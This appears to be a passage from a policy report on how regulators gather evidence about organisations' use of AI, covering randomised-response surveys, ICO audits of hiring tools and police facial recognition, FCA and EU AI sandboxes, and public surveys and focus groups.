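A yes doesn't prove that a firm has done what the question asks about, which is the method's attraction. But about 75 of the 300 firms have done it, and all 75 say yes, making up about half of the yes group. A yes therefore raises the probability that a firm has done it from 25% to about 50%, which a nervous lawyer could work out.

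The random yeses also make the estimate less precise. With 300 replies, the margin of error is about 8.5 points, compared with about 5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. Matching that precision would take 900 replies. With 105 full replies, as in the 2026 finance survey, the estimate would range from about 11% to 39%.

The method fails if firms ignore the instruction to say yes, and a firm that has done nothing wrong may refuse to tell its regulator that it has. If 20 of the 100 firms told to say yes answer no, the regulator sees 130 yeses and estimates the share at 15% instead of the true 25%. If the true share were only 5%, the same 20 refusals would produce an estimate of minus 5%, which is impossible and would at least reveal the problem.

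Evidence that randomised response works comes mostly from surveys of individuals. In 2005 Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues combined six studies in which researchers already knew each person's true answer. Randomised response produced wrong answers 38% of the time, which is better than the 49% for other methods but still far from reliable.

The evidence for firms is thinner and less encouraging. Bianca Clausen, Aart Kraay and Peter Murrell used a coin-toss version of the technique in a World Bank survey of Nigerian businesses in 2008 and 2009, to find out which managers were holding back about corruption. Someone who follows the rule, tossing a coin before each of seven questions, will say no to all seven less than 1% of the time, so managers who said no far too often were probably not following it. The researchers judged 13% of respondents very likely to be holding back, and these managers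 admitted to less wrongdoing when a direct question implied that they were personally involved. The technique can detect reticence among managers, but there seems to be no study that checks firms' randomised answers against records, and none that applies the technique to AI.

This method would be harder to use in a regulator's survey than in an interview in Nigeria. Several people may read a company's reply before it goes out, and few lawyers will let a firm tell its regulator in writing that it broke the law when somebody's birthday determined the answer. Firms would find the method easier to accept if a university or polling company collected the replies and passed on only totals.

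The method also doesn't correct misclassification. An employer that mistakenly believes its recruiters make every decision will answer no, whether or not a birthday question masks its reply. The method suits questions where the respondent knows the answer and has a reason to hide it, such as whether the firm skipped a bias test that its own policy requires.

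## Audits carried out with consent

In a consensual audit, the regulator's staff read a firm's internal documents, question its employees and watch how the system works. The ICO carries out most of its audits this way and describes each step in a guide to its audits of AI.

### From invitation to follow-up

The ICO decides which organisations to invite based on risk, which it judges from complaints, reported data breaches, news stories and whistleblowers' reports. It also considers organisations that volunteer. The ICO can learn little from a single refusal, since the firm may just be busy, but it can count refusals across an industry to see how much of that industry the audits will miss.

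Once an organisation agrees to an audit, the two sides meet to decide what it will cover. The guide lists 13 possible areas, including human review, statistical accuracy, bias and contracts with other companies. The scope also depends on whether the organisation developed the AI system, supplies it as a service or bought it, according to the template for the ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*. The meeting can therefore reveal that an organisation misunderstands its role. If the organisation asks to leave out human review, the auditors can ask why, whereas someone answering a letter can skip a question without explanation.

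Before the visit, the auditors request policies, DPIAs, technical specifications, product design documents, training modules and risk registers. Comparing these can reveal faults that no single document shows. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the ICO's report on its audits of companies that provide hiring software, describes a maker of assessment games that had not reviewed its DPIAs since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool. Someone who read only the DPIAs would not have known about the changes.

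The audit takes three to five days, and part of it is done by video. Auditors interview staff, look at examples of how the system handles personal data and, where appropriate, test controls. Interviews can show that a safeguard exists only on paper. At the same games company, the relevant staff did not fully know which safeguards should have been in place.

Auditors can also check how a policy works in practice. Another provider's privacy policy said that it kept people's profiles for a year, but it restarted the year each time it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. If the ICO had asked about this by letter, the company would probably have answered "one year".

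Auditors can measure a fault like this with a random sample. If they pick 50 profiles and find that the provider first collected 35 of them more than a year ago, the share of overdue profiles in the whole database is probably between 56% and 81%. If a new random sample of 50 at the follow-up included only three overdue profiles, that would be good evidence that the share had fallen.

At the end of each day the auditors raise their concerns, and the organisation can offer more evidence. They usually send a draft report within 10 to 15 working days of the visit, giving each area an assurance rating of high, reasonable, limited or very limited. The ratings show how confident the auditors are that the organisation has procedures that keep it within the law, not whether anyone has been harmed.

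The organisation must then accept, partially accept or reject each recommendation, and state who will carry it out and when. Such specific commitments are harder to evade than a general promise. The ICO publishes an executive summary but not the detailed findings. According to its page for organisations considering an audit, it keeps the summary online for a year and carries out a follow-up review about six months after the audit. The follow-up lets the ICO check each promise against evidence, although it acknowledges in its guide that a visit of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive".

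### The audits of hiring tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or provide AI for finding, screening and assessing job applicants. The audits excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as software that detects emotions in video interviews. The auditors issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes.

The ICO has not published the number of companies it audited, describing them only as "several" in its press release. It made more than 1,500 recommendations in 71 audits in 2022/23, about 21 per audit, and its later audits of police forces produced a similar average. At that rate, the 296 recommendations from the hiring-tool audits would mean about 14 companies. The true number may be lower, because each hiring-tool audit covered ten areas and may have produced more recommendations than usual. The case studies don't show the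 number either, because "Organisation A" is a database company in one chapter and the games company in another.

Most of the providers had tested their tools for accuracy, and many monitored bias. But several guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, to check for bias. They generally could not show that the guesses were reliable enough, so a biased tool might have passed. Such a provider could truthfully write to a regulator that it tests for bias, even if its test was unreliable.

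The auditors also found that most providers had reused applicants' information to train or test their tools, and often could not show that this was compatible with the reason for collecting it. Some providers wrongly classed themselves as "processors", companies that handle data only on a client's instructions and so have fewer legal duties. One provider's privacy policy referred applicants to the employers' policies for details, and those policies referred them back to the provider's.

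Since the ICO audited only providers, the findings leave out much of what employers did with the tools.

| What the auditors found at providers | What only employers could show |
|---|---|
| Some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics | How many recruiters used the filter |
| Most tools gave grades, scores or suggestions meant to support a recruiter | Whether anyone looked at the low scorers |
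| One provider had launched a tool after checking only that it was "at least better than random" | How far recruiters relied on its grades |
| Some providers built databases from people's online profiles | Whom recruiters contacted or passed over as a result |

The ICO reported that providers had designed all the hiring tools only to support human decisions. It later questioned employers by letter and in meetings, and judged that 16 of 37 were probably letting software make the decisions. In 2023 it had planned consensual audits and other engagement with both providers and users of hiring AI, but it used the lighter method of letters and meetings for the employers.

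A provider's records can still help a regulator decide which employers to approach next. Some of the audited companies count how often recruiters change the tool's grades. A regulator could ask for that count for each customer, though the provider may need its customers' permission to share it. An employer whose recruiters had changed none of 5,000 grades would be a good choice.

Employers choosing hiring software cannot find out which providers had which faults, including which one kept profiles indefinitely. After a freedom of information request in November 2024, the ICO (2024) released the 42 advisory notes but removed anything that identified the companies. It argued, perhaps rightly, that naming them could make other organisations less willing to take part and less candid.

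### Who refuses

The best figures on how often organisations refuse these audits are old. In 2010/11, the ICO offered free audits to private businesses and only 19% accepted, compared with 71% of public sector organisations. Information Age reported that 30% of the organisations the ICO rated high-risk accepted.

Press accounts differ on what the 19% refers to. Computer Weekly's *ICO calls on UK businesses to open their doors to audits* describes it as a share of the businesses the ICO contacted, while Information Age describes it as a share of those that had reported a data breach that year. If Information Age is right, these businesses had more reason than most to avoid an inspection, so ordinary businesses might have accepted more often.

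The 30% acceptance rate among high-risk organisations does not show that the others refused because they were risky. If four in five of the high-risk organisations were businesses, and businesses and public bodies accepted at their usual rates, 29% would have accepted.

When the figures came out, Young, a lawyer at Covington, wrote that the ICO could compel only some public bodies to undergo an audit and could only ask private companies. Some of the 71% may therefore have agreed because the ICO could have insisted. The commissioner, Christopher Graham, called an audit a "badge of honour" and complained that many lenders and direct marketing companies were still resisting. An executive at the security firm SafeNet told Computer Weekly that organisations worried about what would happen if an audit exposed weaknesses they should have known about, and that the ICO needed to reassure them that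 volunteering would not expose them to fines.

Since 2018 the ICO has been able to serve an assessment notice, which compels a private or public organisation to allow an audit. The ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual* reserves these notices for high risks and continual non-compliance. A company that declines a voluntary audit today knows the ICO could come back with a notice, so companies probably accept more often than they did in 2011.

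The ICO does not appear to have published a refusal rate since then, although it regularly reports how many recommendations organisations accept. It could publish how many organisations in each sector it invited, how many declined and how many never replied, without identifying anyone.

### What the ratings say about everyone else

In 2022/23 the ICO issued 59 assurance ratings: 12 high, 33 reasonable, 12 limited and two very limited. The top two grades made up 76% of the total. Each rating covers one area of one audit, and few if any of these audits were about AI.

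The result also depends heavily on which sectors the ICO visited. Health bodies, mostly Scottish, received 26 of the 59 ratings, and only one of those was below reasonable. Without the health bodies, the share of ratings in the top two grades falls to 61%. All four police ratings were limited, and the four in education were limited or very limited. The general private sector received three ratings, too few to support any conclusion about British companies.

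Refusals add much more uncertainty. Suppose the ICO invites 100 businesses, 19 accept and 76% of those, or 14, have reasonable controls or better. The share among all 100 is 14% if none of the other 81 have such controls and 95% if they all do. If 71 of 100 public bodies accept and the same 76% rate applies, the range is 54% to 83%. These examples combine acceptance rates from 2010/11 with ratings from 2022/23, so they only illustrate how much more refusals matter in the private sector.

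Judging which end of the range is closer to the truth would require knowing why organisations took part. The ICO invites organisations that look risky, which should make the ratings worse than average, but those that accept may be more confident than those that decline, which should make the ratings better. The ICO could get some idea of the second effect by comparing the number of complaints it receives about organisations that accepted with the number about similar ones that declined.

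Recent audits still tend to be of public bodies. Of the 37 audit reports that the ICO had issued before it launched a new audit framework in 2024, 16 were in criminal justice, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO launches audit framework to aid organisations’ compliance*.

### Police forces using facial recognition

The ICO's clearest recent audits of AI deployers are of police forces. Live facial recognition compares faces on camera in public places with a watchlist, and retrospective facial recognition compares an existing image, such as a CCTV still, with a database.

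The ICO began its audits of police facial recognition with South Wales Police and Gwent Police. It agreed the scope with the two forces and was "encouraged" by what it found, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The ICO (2025) cautioned that this did not amount to approval for other forces to use the technology.

Results from more forces were less favourable. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that by August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all accepted or partially accepted. The forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training, better records of where images came from, and checks on accuracy and bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that compliance was better for live than for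 retrospective use. An audit of the system's supplier could not have shown whether staff understand their own part in using it.

But the ICO learned of one serious fault from outside its audits. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested an algorithm that police use for retrospective searches. The algorithm's error rates differed significantly between white people and Black or Asian people, and between genders and age groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

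In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier about the fault in the algorithm, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The ICO had published its first police audit by then. The algorithm ran on the Police National Database, which forces across the country share, and an audit whose scope is agreed with one or two forces can easily miss a fault in a national system.

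Auditors who review only policies and procedures will also find it hard to learn how officers act on a match. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know that a retrospective match was intelligence, not evidence, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Data protection auditors could look for these problems by checking what officers did after a few past matches.

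### Scope, notice and cost

Agreeing the scope with an organisation helps auditors gain access and lets them concentrate on real risks, but it also makes audits hard to compare. The ICO warns readers in its template not to compare its reports, because each has its own scope. For the hiring tools, the ICO reviewed the same ten areas at every provider, so it could describe common faults. A regulator that lets organisations negotiate should record which areas they ask to drop, because the requests are informative even when the auditors never examine those areas. For example, it would be a finding if eight out of ten employers wanted to leave out human review.

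Notice gives an organisation time to prepare. The ICO found that some providers of hiring tools had completed their DPIAs "just prior to the audit", and others had not dated theirs. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police identified possible accuracy and bias risks in its live facial recognition and paused its use before the ICO's audit. The ICO does not say whether the coming audit prompted this. If it did, the public benefited before the auditors arrived, but auditors who see only the improved practice learn less about how an organisation normally operates.

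Organisations also draw up the interview schedule, in consultation with the auditors, and have good reason to put forward their best-informed staff. Surprise visits don't fit well with consent, but auditors can leave some choices until the day of the visit, such as which case files to open and whom to interview from a staff list.

The ICO doesn't charge for its audits, so its auditors don't depend on payment from the organisation they audit. A firm that pays for its own test, as New York City's employers do, can choose an easy test. The database company in the hiring audits had brought in an outside firm to test for bias, and that firm used only artificial data.

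Free audits strain the regulator's budget. The 71 audits in 2022/23 took more than 1,280 hours of interviews, about 18 hours each, not counting reading and writing. At 71 audits a year, the ICO would need about 117 years to audit each of the UK's roughly 8,300 large businesses once, even if it audited nobody else.

### Whether accepted recommendations change anything

The hiring-tool companies accepted 97% of the 296 recommendations and partially accepted the other 3%. In 2022/23, organisations accepted or partially accepted more than 99% of recommendations.

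These rates are probably high partly because organisations that expected to disagree with the ICO could decline the audit. Those that accepted it gain little by rejecting advice from a regulator that can still take enforcement action. Some of the advice is also easy to follow. One organisation in 2022/23 described a few of the recommendations it received as "quite trivial".

The evidence that the hiring-tool companies carried out the recommendations is weaker than the evidence that they accepted them. In its report, the ICO says that it followed up with "certain organisations" that had significant outstanding risks, and confirmed that they had done work towards carrying out the recommendations. In its press release, the ICO (2024) says that it followed up with the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented the actions. Because the same release quotes one of the audited companies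 as still "actively working to implement" them, the report's more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

Across its audits in general, the ICO found in 2022/23 that organisations had completed or were carrying out 96% of the recommendations they had accepted. This is better evidence because it comes from follow-up reviews, though the ICO completed only 25 of those that year. The figure also counts unfinished work as success and gives a new line in a privacy notice the same weight as a fix to a biased tool. An organisation that completed 20 minor recommendations and ignored one urgent one would score 95%.

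A regulator can better measure whether an organisation acts on an audit by recording a figure for each important recommendation during the audit. For the providers that guessed applicants' ethnicity, this could be the number of profiles that contain a guess. If 400,000 profiles contained one at the audit and 390,000 still do six months later, the provider has changed little, even if it has rewritten its policy.

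## Sandboxes and supervised live tests

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator can watch an AI system while its developers are still changing it, whereas auditors usually arrive after the system is in use. Developers apply to take part in return for benefits such as advice, computing power or a relaxation of a rule. The FCA opened its Regulatory Sandbox for financial firms in 2016, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions. Data protection authorities later adopted the idea.

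### From application to exit report

A regulator starts to learn from a sandbox before admitting any firms, because applications show what firms want to build and which rules worry them. Rejected applications are as useful for this as successful ones. The regulator then picks a few projects and agrees a testing plan with each firm. The plan should specify the customers or data involved, the harms to look for, the figures the firm will hand over and the results that would stop the test.

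The size of a test affects which harms it is likely to reveal. Suppose a lender tests a chatbot that discusses repayment with customers in debt, and it gives harmful advice in one conversation in 1,000. A test of 500 conversations has only a 39% chance of including at least one with harmful advice. The lender would need about 3,000 conversations to raise the chance to 95%, and someone would still have to recognise the bad advice. If the harm falls mostly on one group, such as people with poor mental health, the lender should recruit more of them for the test.

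During the test the firm normally runs the system and reports the results, so the regulator depends on the firm's count of errors. The regulator can reduce that dependence by agreeing with the firm at the start that the regulator's staff will choose and read a random sample of the records. At the end, an exit report sets out what the parties tested, what went wrong and which questions remain unanswered.

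### The Supercharged Sandbox

The FCA runs two schemes for AI, one for experiments and one for systems nearly ready for customers. The experiments take place in the Supercharged Sandbox, a secure cloud platform with powerful processors, AI software, expert mentors and synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones). According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, it chose 22 of 132 applicants (one in six) for the first cohort, which began in September 2025, and 21 of 199 (about one in ten) for the second, which runs from July to December 2026.

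Most of the second cohort appear to be technology suppliers and young companies. The exceptions include Scottish Widows, a large pensions and insurance company, and the Money Advice Trust, a debt charity. The cohort's projects cover payments that AI agents make on a customer's behalf, fraud detection, and access to financial services for vulnerable people.

The selection panel asks whether a project is new, is feasible in the time available, is likely to benefit consumers, firms or markets, and needs the platform. It also looks for a realistic testing plan. The cohort ends with a showcase, where firms present their own work to the industry and regulators. A showcase is a weaker output than an exit report because a firm can leave out whatever failed.

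Synthetic data limits the findings too. FinTech Global's *Napier AI joins FCA Supercharged Sandbox* (2025) describes how Napier AI, a compliance software company, joined to build models that detect money laundering and test them on synthetic data. A model can be very good at finding the laundering patterns built into the data and still miss the methods criminals currently use. The FCA learns which techniques are promising and what firms find difficult to build, but little about how the finished tool would treat a bank's customers.

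### AI Live Testing

The second scheme, AI Live Testing, involves real customers. Seven firms joined the first cohort in October 2025: NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, the lender Gain Credit, the home insurer Homeprotect and a smaller company, Snorkl. The FCA reported that many of their projects were for retail customers, including support for people in debt, financial advice and complaints handling. The FCA (2026) announced that another group of eight firms began testing in April 2026, including Barclays, UBS, the credit reference agency Experian and, again, Scottish Widows. The new projects include credit score insights, payments by AI agents and customer identity checks.

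Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, each test has three phases. In the first, the firm and the FCA discuss the system's use and design, who oversees it and what could go wrong. In the second, they examine whether the firm's tests and monitoring address those risks. In the third, the firm runs the system in the market and evaluates the results with the FCA, which may ask for the monitoring data. Advai, an AI testing company, gives technical support and sees everything firms send. A cohort's tests last about six months.

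The FCA defines an AI system as the model together with its input and output controls, its setting, and the people who supervise it. In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, explains that the FCA thinks the risks of an AI use can be understood only in the context of the firm using it. Towers values the scheme as a source of "material intelligence" about what is happening in practice.

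This wide view helps with bought-in software. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports firms' complaints that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases and margins of error. A live test can measure how often the system gives wrong answers even if the supplier explains nothing. Some respondents argued that consistently good outcomes might give enough assurance where nobody can trace the model's reasoning. That argument holds for the kinds of customer in the test but is weaker for others.

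### The October 2026 good practice paper

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), its first guidance to draw on both schemes. It gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, taken from the two schemes, ordinary supervision and meetings with the industry. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three subjects: the treatment of consumers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep its services running. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) reports that one of the lessons is the risk of "overreliance" on AI providers.

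Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. The two schemes had offered 58 places in total by then, three of them taken by Scottish Widows, so the FCA must have found out about most of the 200 in other ways.

The guidance also changes what later inquiries will find. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare their AI uses with the good and poor practices and to have evidence ready, because it expects closer supervision. Some firms will improve their controls, but others will only learn to use the guidance's vocabulary, and the FCA will find it harder to tell the two apart from a written reply.

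The good practice paper does not evaluate the schemes. The FCA first promised an evaluation of AI Live Testing for late 2026 and now plans it for the first quarter of 2027, after the second cohort finishes. Until then, outsiders cannot check how many tests uncovered a serious fault or how many firms changed or abandoned a system as a result.

### A Norwegian welfare agency's prediction model

Data protection sandboxes usually address a legal question. Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, selected four projects from 25 applications for the first round of its AI sandbox in 2021. One came from NAV, the national labour and welfare agency, which arranges meetings with people on long-term sick leave and their employers. Some of these meetings are unnecessary because the person is about to return to work. NAV wanted a model to predict how long each absence would last, to help its advisers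 decide whom to invite.

The authority and NAV worked through the plan together and published a report. They concluded that NAV had a legal basis for using the predictions to support its advisers' decisions. The law did not clearly allow NAV to train the model, because training required the records of many people whose sick leave had already ended and who would gain nothing from the project. NAV would need a firmer legal basis for that. They also considered what advisers would have to know about a prediction to disagree with it.

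A letter asking NAV about its AI would probably not have revealed the legal problem with training a model on old case files, since NAV had no system in use to describe. Any agency that wants to train a model this way under similar laws has the same problem.

The ICO has run a similar sandbox since 2019 and also publishes exit reports on individual projects. It reassures participants that an accidental breach during sandbox work will not immediately lead to enforcement, but it does not exempt them from the law.

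### The EU's sandboxes and protection from fines

The EU's AI Act goes further and writes protection from fines into law. Authorities cannot impose administrative fines on a provider for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection, if the authority responsible for them actively supervised the project and gave guidance. Providers remain liable for damage to other people, and the authority can suspend a test if it finds a significant risk that the provider cannot reduce.

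In the earlier disclosure formula, this brings the reduced penalty, f, close to zero for what happens inside the sandbox. It does not help a firm that is worried about a product it already sells.

A provider leaving a sandbox can ask for written proof of what it did there, and the authority must provide an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The provider can use these documents to help show that its system complies with the Act, and the bodies that check compliance must take them positively into account. The public sees the exit report only if both the provider and the authority agree.

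Requiring the provider's agreement to publication could make the published reports misleading. Suppose a country completes 20 projects, of which 12 go well and eight go badly. If 11 of the successful providers agree to publication and only two of the others do, 85% of the 13 published reports will be favourable, although only 60% of the projects went well. The Act partly corrects for this by requiring authorities to report every year on their sandboxes, including incidents and lessons learned. Authorities could also publish the number of projects that ended without a public report.

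The Act originally required each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Deployers cannot apply alone, but a provider can apply in partnership with one. For example, a hiring-software company could apply with an employer that uses its product. Authorities that want to know how AI systems are used, as well as how they are designed, should encourage joint applications.

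| Scheme | What it examines | What the public sees | What it offers on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | Early products, mostly on artificial data | Firms' names and a showcase | No approval or endorsement |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Nearly finished systems with real customers | One evaluation of the whole pilot | Guidance and, in some cases, waivers of rules |
| ICO sandbox | Legal questions about a project | Reports on individual projects | Reassurance about accidental breaches |
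| EU AI Act sandboxes | Systems before they go on sale | Exit reports if both sides agree, and yearly summaries | No fines under the Act if the provider follows the plan and guidance in good faith |

### Who applies, and what they gain

The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that firms up to two years old submitted around 70% of applications to the Regulatory Sandbox. Across the sandbox and a related advice service, 92% of firms were using the services for the first time, and 37% of applications involved AI, up from 31% in 2025. The 37% figure describes what applicants are working on and is a poor guide to the share of financial firms that use AI, which the Bank of England and the FCA measure in their surveys.

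The FCA also estimates that around 71% of past sandbox firms were still active in September 2026. The figure is hard to interpret because firms have had anywhere from months to ten years in which to fail, and there is no comparison with similar firms that stayed out. An active firm may also have dropped the product it tested, and the FCA is still looking into this.

Better evidence on what firms gain from sandboxes comes from a Bank for International Settlements study by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche. The FCA admitted firms to its sandbox in successive cohorts, so the economists could compare firms that had entered with firms that had not. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital than those that had not entered, and their chance of raising any capital was 50% higher. The effect was stronger for small and young firms, which investors know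 least about.

Comparing firms before and after they enter controls for fixed differences between them, such as a well-connected founder. It doesn't rule out that firms apply just when their prospects are improving, or that the FCA picks those about to do well. The study is still good evidence that admission is valuable, which helps explain why 199 organisations competed for 21 places. It is mainly about money, so it can't show whether customers of the sandbox firms fared better.

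### Established systems and unwilling firms

Sandboxes are a poor way to find AI that organisations already use. To enter the FCA's AI Live Testing, a firm must have a working prototype and plan to launch it within a few months. A credit model that a bank has run since 2019 would not qualify, no matter how many applicants it rejects. The FCA also warns that uses in human resources, IT, marketing and legal work may be ineligible, so a bank's hiring software would probably not qualify either. These limits make sense for a scheme meant to help firms launch financial products, but they exclude much of what a regulator would want to know about deployers.

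Firms with something to hide have no reason to apply. The FCA also selects for good behaviour among the firms that do. Applicants to AI Live Testing must already have identified their system's risks and done some testing, and they must be willing to share findings openly. This makes the tests run more smoothly, but it means the regulator can infer very little about other firms' candour from that of the participants.

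If well-prepared banks selected for a test cannot measure whether a chatbot treats vulnerable customers fairly, even with the FCA's help, a small lender working alone probably can't either. If the banks succeed, the small lender may still be unable to do the same, because it may lack the staff that made their success possible.

Firms may also behave differently once supervision ends. Suppose three employees check every answer from the debt chatbot during the test. At 60 answers a day, they can spend about 20 minutes on each one. After the launch there are 1,200 answers a day, and the same three people have about a minute for each. The policy still requires a human check, and the exit report is still accurate about the test, but the firm has largely stopped doing the check that the report describes.

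A regulator can prepare for this by recording a few numbers when a firm leaves the test, such as cases per reviewer and the share of answers that reviewers changed, and asking for the same numbers six months later. The firm should agree to this when it enters, while it still wants the place. The FCA's terms of reference cover monitoring during the test but do not require this later check.

### Too close, and too flattering?

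Critics complain that sandboxes give firms credibility they haven't earned. Selection attracts press coverage, as the trade press report about Napier AI shows, and a selection rate of one in ten makes it look like a prize. The FCA states that taking part in the Supercharged Sandbox does not indicate approval or endorsement, but investors seem to value admission to the older Regulatory Sandbox.

Defenders can reply that the signal is partly deserved, because the FCA has read the application and rejected most of the others, and a young firm that understands its legal duties is a safer investment. This is plausible for the older sandbox but less convincing for the Supercharged Sandbox, whose published criteria cover novelty, feasibility, benefit and need for support, but not the firm's record of compliance. A customer who takes "selected by the FCA" to mean "safe" is mistaken. Publishing what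 each test found, including the failures, would inform customers and investors better than a list of names.

The other complaint is that regulators grow too close to the firms they help. Staff who have spent six months trying to get a product launched may be slow to see its faults. The FCA asks applicants to AI Live Testing to show potential to contribute to economic growth, and Towers writes about working with firms "to establish a consensus on the way forward". Customers are not part of that discussion, although some respondents to the original proposal suggested involving them in the testing. The Supercharged Sandbox also relies on NVIDIA, the technology company NayaOne and the AI developer Anthropic for its tools, while the FCA warns the industry about depending too much on AI providers.

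However, a regulator that keeps its distance may not understand the technology well enough to regulate it. AI Live Testing has some safeguards. A panel from several parts of the FCA decides who gets in, and the FCA can end a firm's participation at any time. Fifteen places among roughly 40,000 regulated firms are also unlikely to change the outlook of the whole FCA. There is no strong evidence that the FCA has treated participants more gently afterwards, but nobody seems to have tested this. The FCA could publish how often supervisors later took action against sandbox firms and against similar firms that had applied and been rejected.

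Respondents to the FCA's proposal wanted live testing kept separate from supervision, so that what a firm admitted to an adviser would not reach its supervisors. Separation would also prevent sandbox staff from softening the supervisors' view of a firm. But it would keep supervisors from learning what the sandbox had found, and the terms of reference do not promise separation. A workable compromise is for sandbox staff to share general lessons with supervisors freely, name a firm only when customers face serious harm, and tell applicants about that exception before they apply.

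## Surveys of, and complaints from, the people affected

Letters, surveys of firms, audits and sandboxes all depend on what organisations are willing to tell or show a regulator. Job applicants, borrowers and employees can report what happened to them, and they have little reason to protect the organisation. But they often don't know that software was involved.

Research with the public can measure what people think about AI, what they say has happened to them, and what they know about where organisations use it. Opinions are almost no evidence of how organisations use AI. King's College London reported in 2026 that fear of AI's impact on jobs was widespread, which could be true whether one employer in ten used AI or nine in ten. People's experience and knowledge are evidence of what organisations do, but only as far as people have noticed it.

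### What the public has heard of

The best recent UK evidence on what people know comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers invited 5,650 people from a standing panel whose members were picked at random, and 3,513 (62%) took part in October and November 2024. They included extra people on low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the results to match the population.

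Awareness followed news coverage more closely than actual use. Driverless cars were not yet part of everyday life, but 93% of respondents had heard of them, and 90% had heard of police facial recognition. Only 24% had heard of AI being used to predict loan repayment, and only 18% had heard of it being used to assess welfare eligibility, though organisations already used both.

People who have heard that lenders use AI may still not know whether their own lender did. The researchers asked about personal experience only for chatbots, because they expected people to find it hard to say whether AI had played a part in, for example, a loan decision. If borrowers are no better informed than everyone else, about three in four of those refused a loan would have no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

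People's opinions can change even when they haven't noticed anything new. The share of people worried about AI in welfare assessments rose from 44% in the 2022/23 survey to 59%, while awareness of it barely changed. The two surveys covered different people, so the rise is approximate. Opinions are still useful for deciding what to investigate and whom to consult. For example, 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public.

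### Thirty-three jobseekers

The ICO commissioned focus groups to accompany its inquiry among employers. For *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment*, the research agency Revealing Reality recruited 33 adults who had applied for at least one job in the previous three months. It formed one group each for entry-level, graduate and mid-level professional jobs, and a fourth largely of people with negative views of automated decision-making. Half of the participants belonged to groups that biased software might disadvantage.

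The fourth group was hard to recruit because applicants cannot be sure that an employer has used ADM on them. The agency looked for people who had been through hiring processes known to use ADM, screened them carefully and collected documents, but found no one who was certain. A rejected applicant trying to find out alone is even less likely to succeed.

Each group met online for about two hours. The moderators first asked about recent applications without mentioning ADM, then explained it and described four levels, from light filtering to full automation. Most participants assumed ADM was already common, but none could recall an employer telling them about it. They had guessed it was being used when a rejection arrived quickly or when different employers sent identical emails.

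They thought either a machine or a person made each decision, with machines making most of the early ones and people making the later ones. At first, nobody considered a person and a tool deciding together, which is how most employers in the ICO's inquiry described their own process. Many saw a filter on basic requirements as simple administration. Most doubted that fully automated decision-making happened in practice, although they had already said that no human was involved in the early stages. People with such different ideas of what counts as automated would give unreliable answers to a one-line survey question about "automated decisions".

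The people doing the hiring were not always clearer about the law. An agency recruiter, one of three experts the researchers interviewed, mentioned only that there might be a law giving applicants the right to a human review.

Focus groups of this size can show how people think, which words they use and what they would like employers to tell them, but not how common anything is. Even if the 33 participants had been a random sample, up to about 9% of all jobseekers could plausibly remember a notice although none of the 33 did. Many participants also admitted that they do not read privacy policies, so some employers may have notified them in policies they never opened.

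The clues that participants relied on are weak evidence too. An employer can send identical emails even after reading every CV. A quick rejection is stronger evidence, but it may come from a fixed rule about the right to work. Suppose AI screens 30% of applicants and rejects 40% of them within an hour, while 10% of the others are also rejected that fast. Of every 1,000 applicants, 120 of those screened by AI and 70 of the others would receive a quick rejection, so receiving one would raise the chance that AI was involved from 30% to about 63%.

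### Five thousand bank customers

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* has about 150 times as many participants as the focus groups but contains less about what firms do. In April 2026 the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 people with a bank account through its online panel. Yonder set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and internet ability, but neither quotas nor weighting can correct for other differences between people who join online panels and people who don't.

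Yonder asked people how they used AI and what they thought of it, but not whether a bank or insurer had used AI on them. It found that 16% used AI to help with their personal finances, mostly to summarise or explain information. When it listed 12 possible harms from AI in financial services, 68% were highly concerned about misuse of their data and 42% about unfair treatment because of their background, the lowest figure of the 12. That low figure does not show that bias is uncommon, since customers can rarely compare their treatment with anyone else's.

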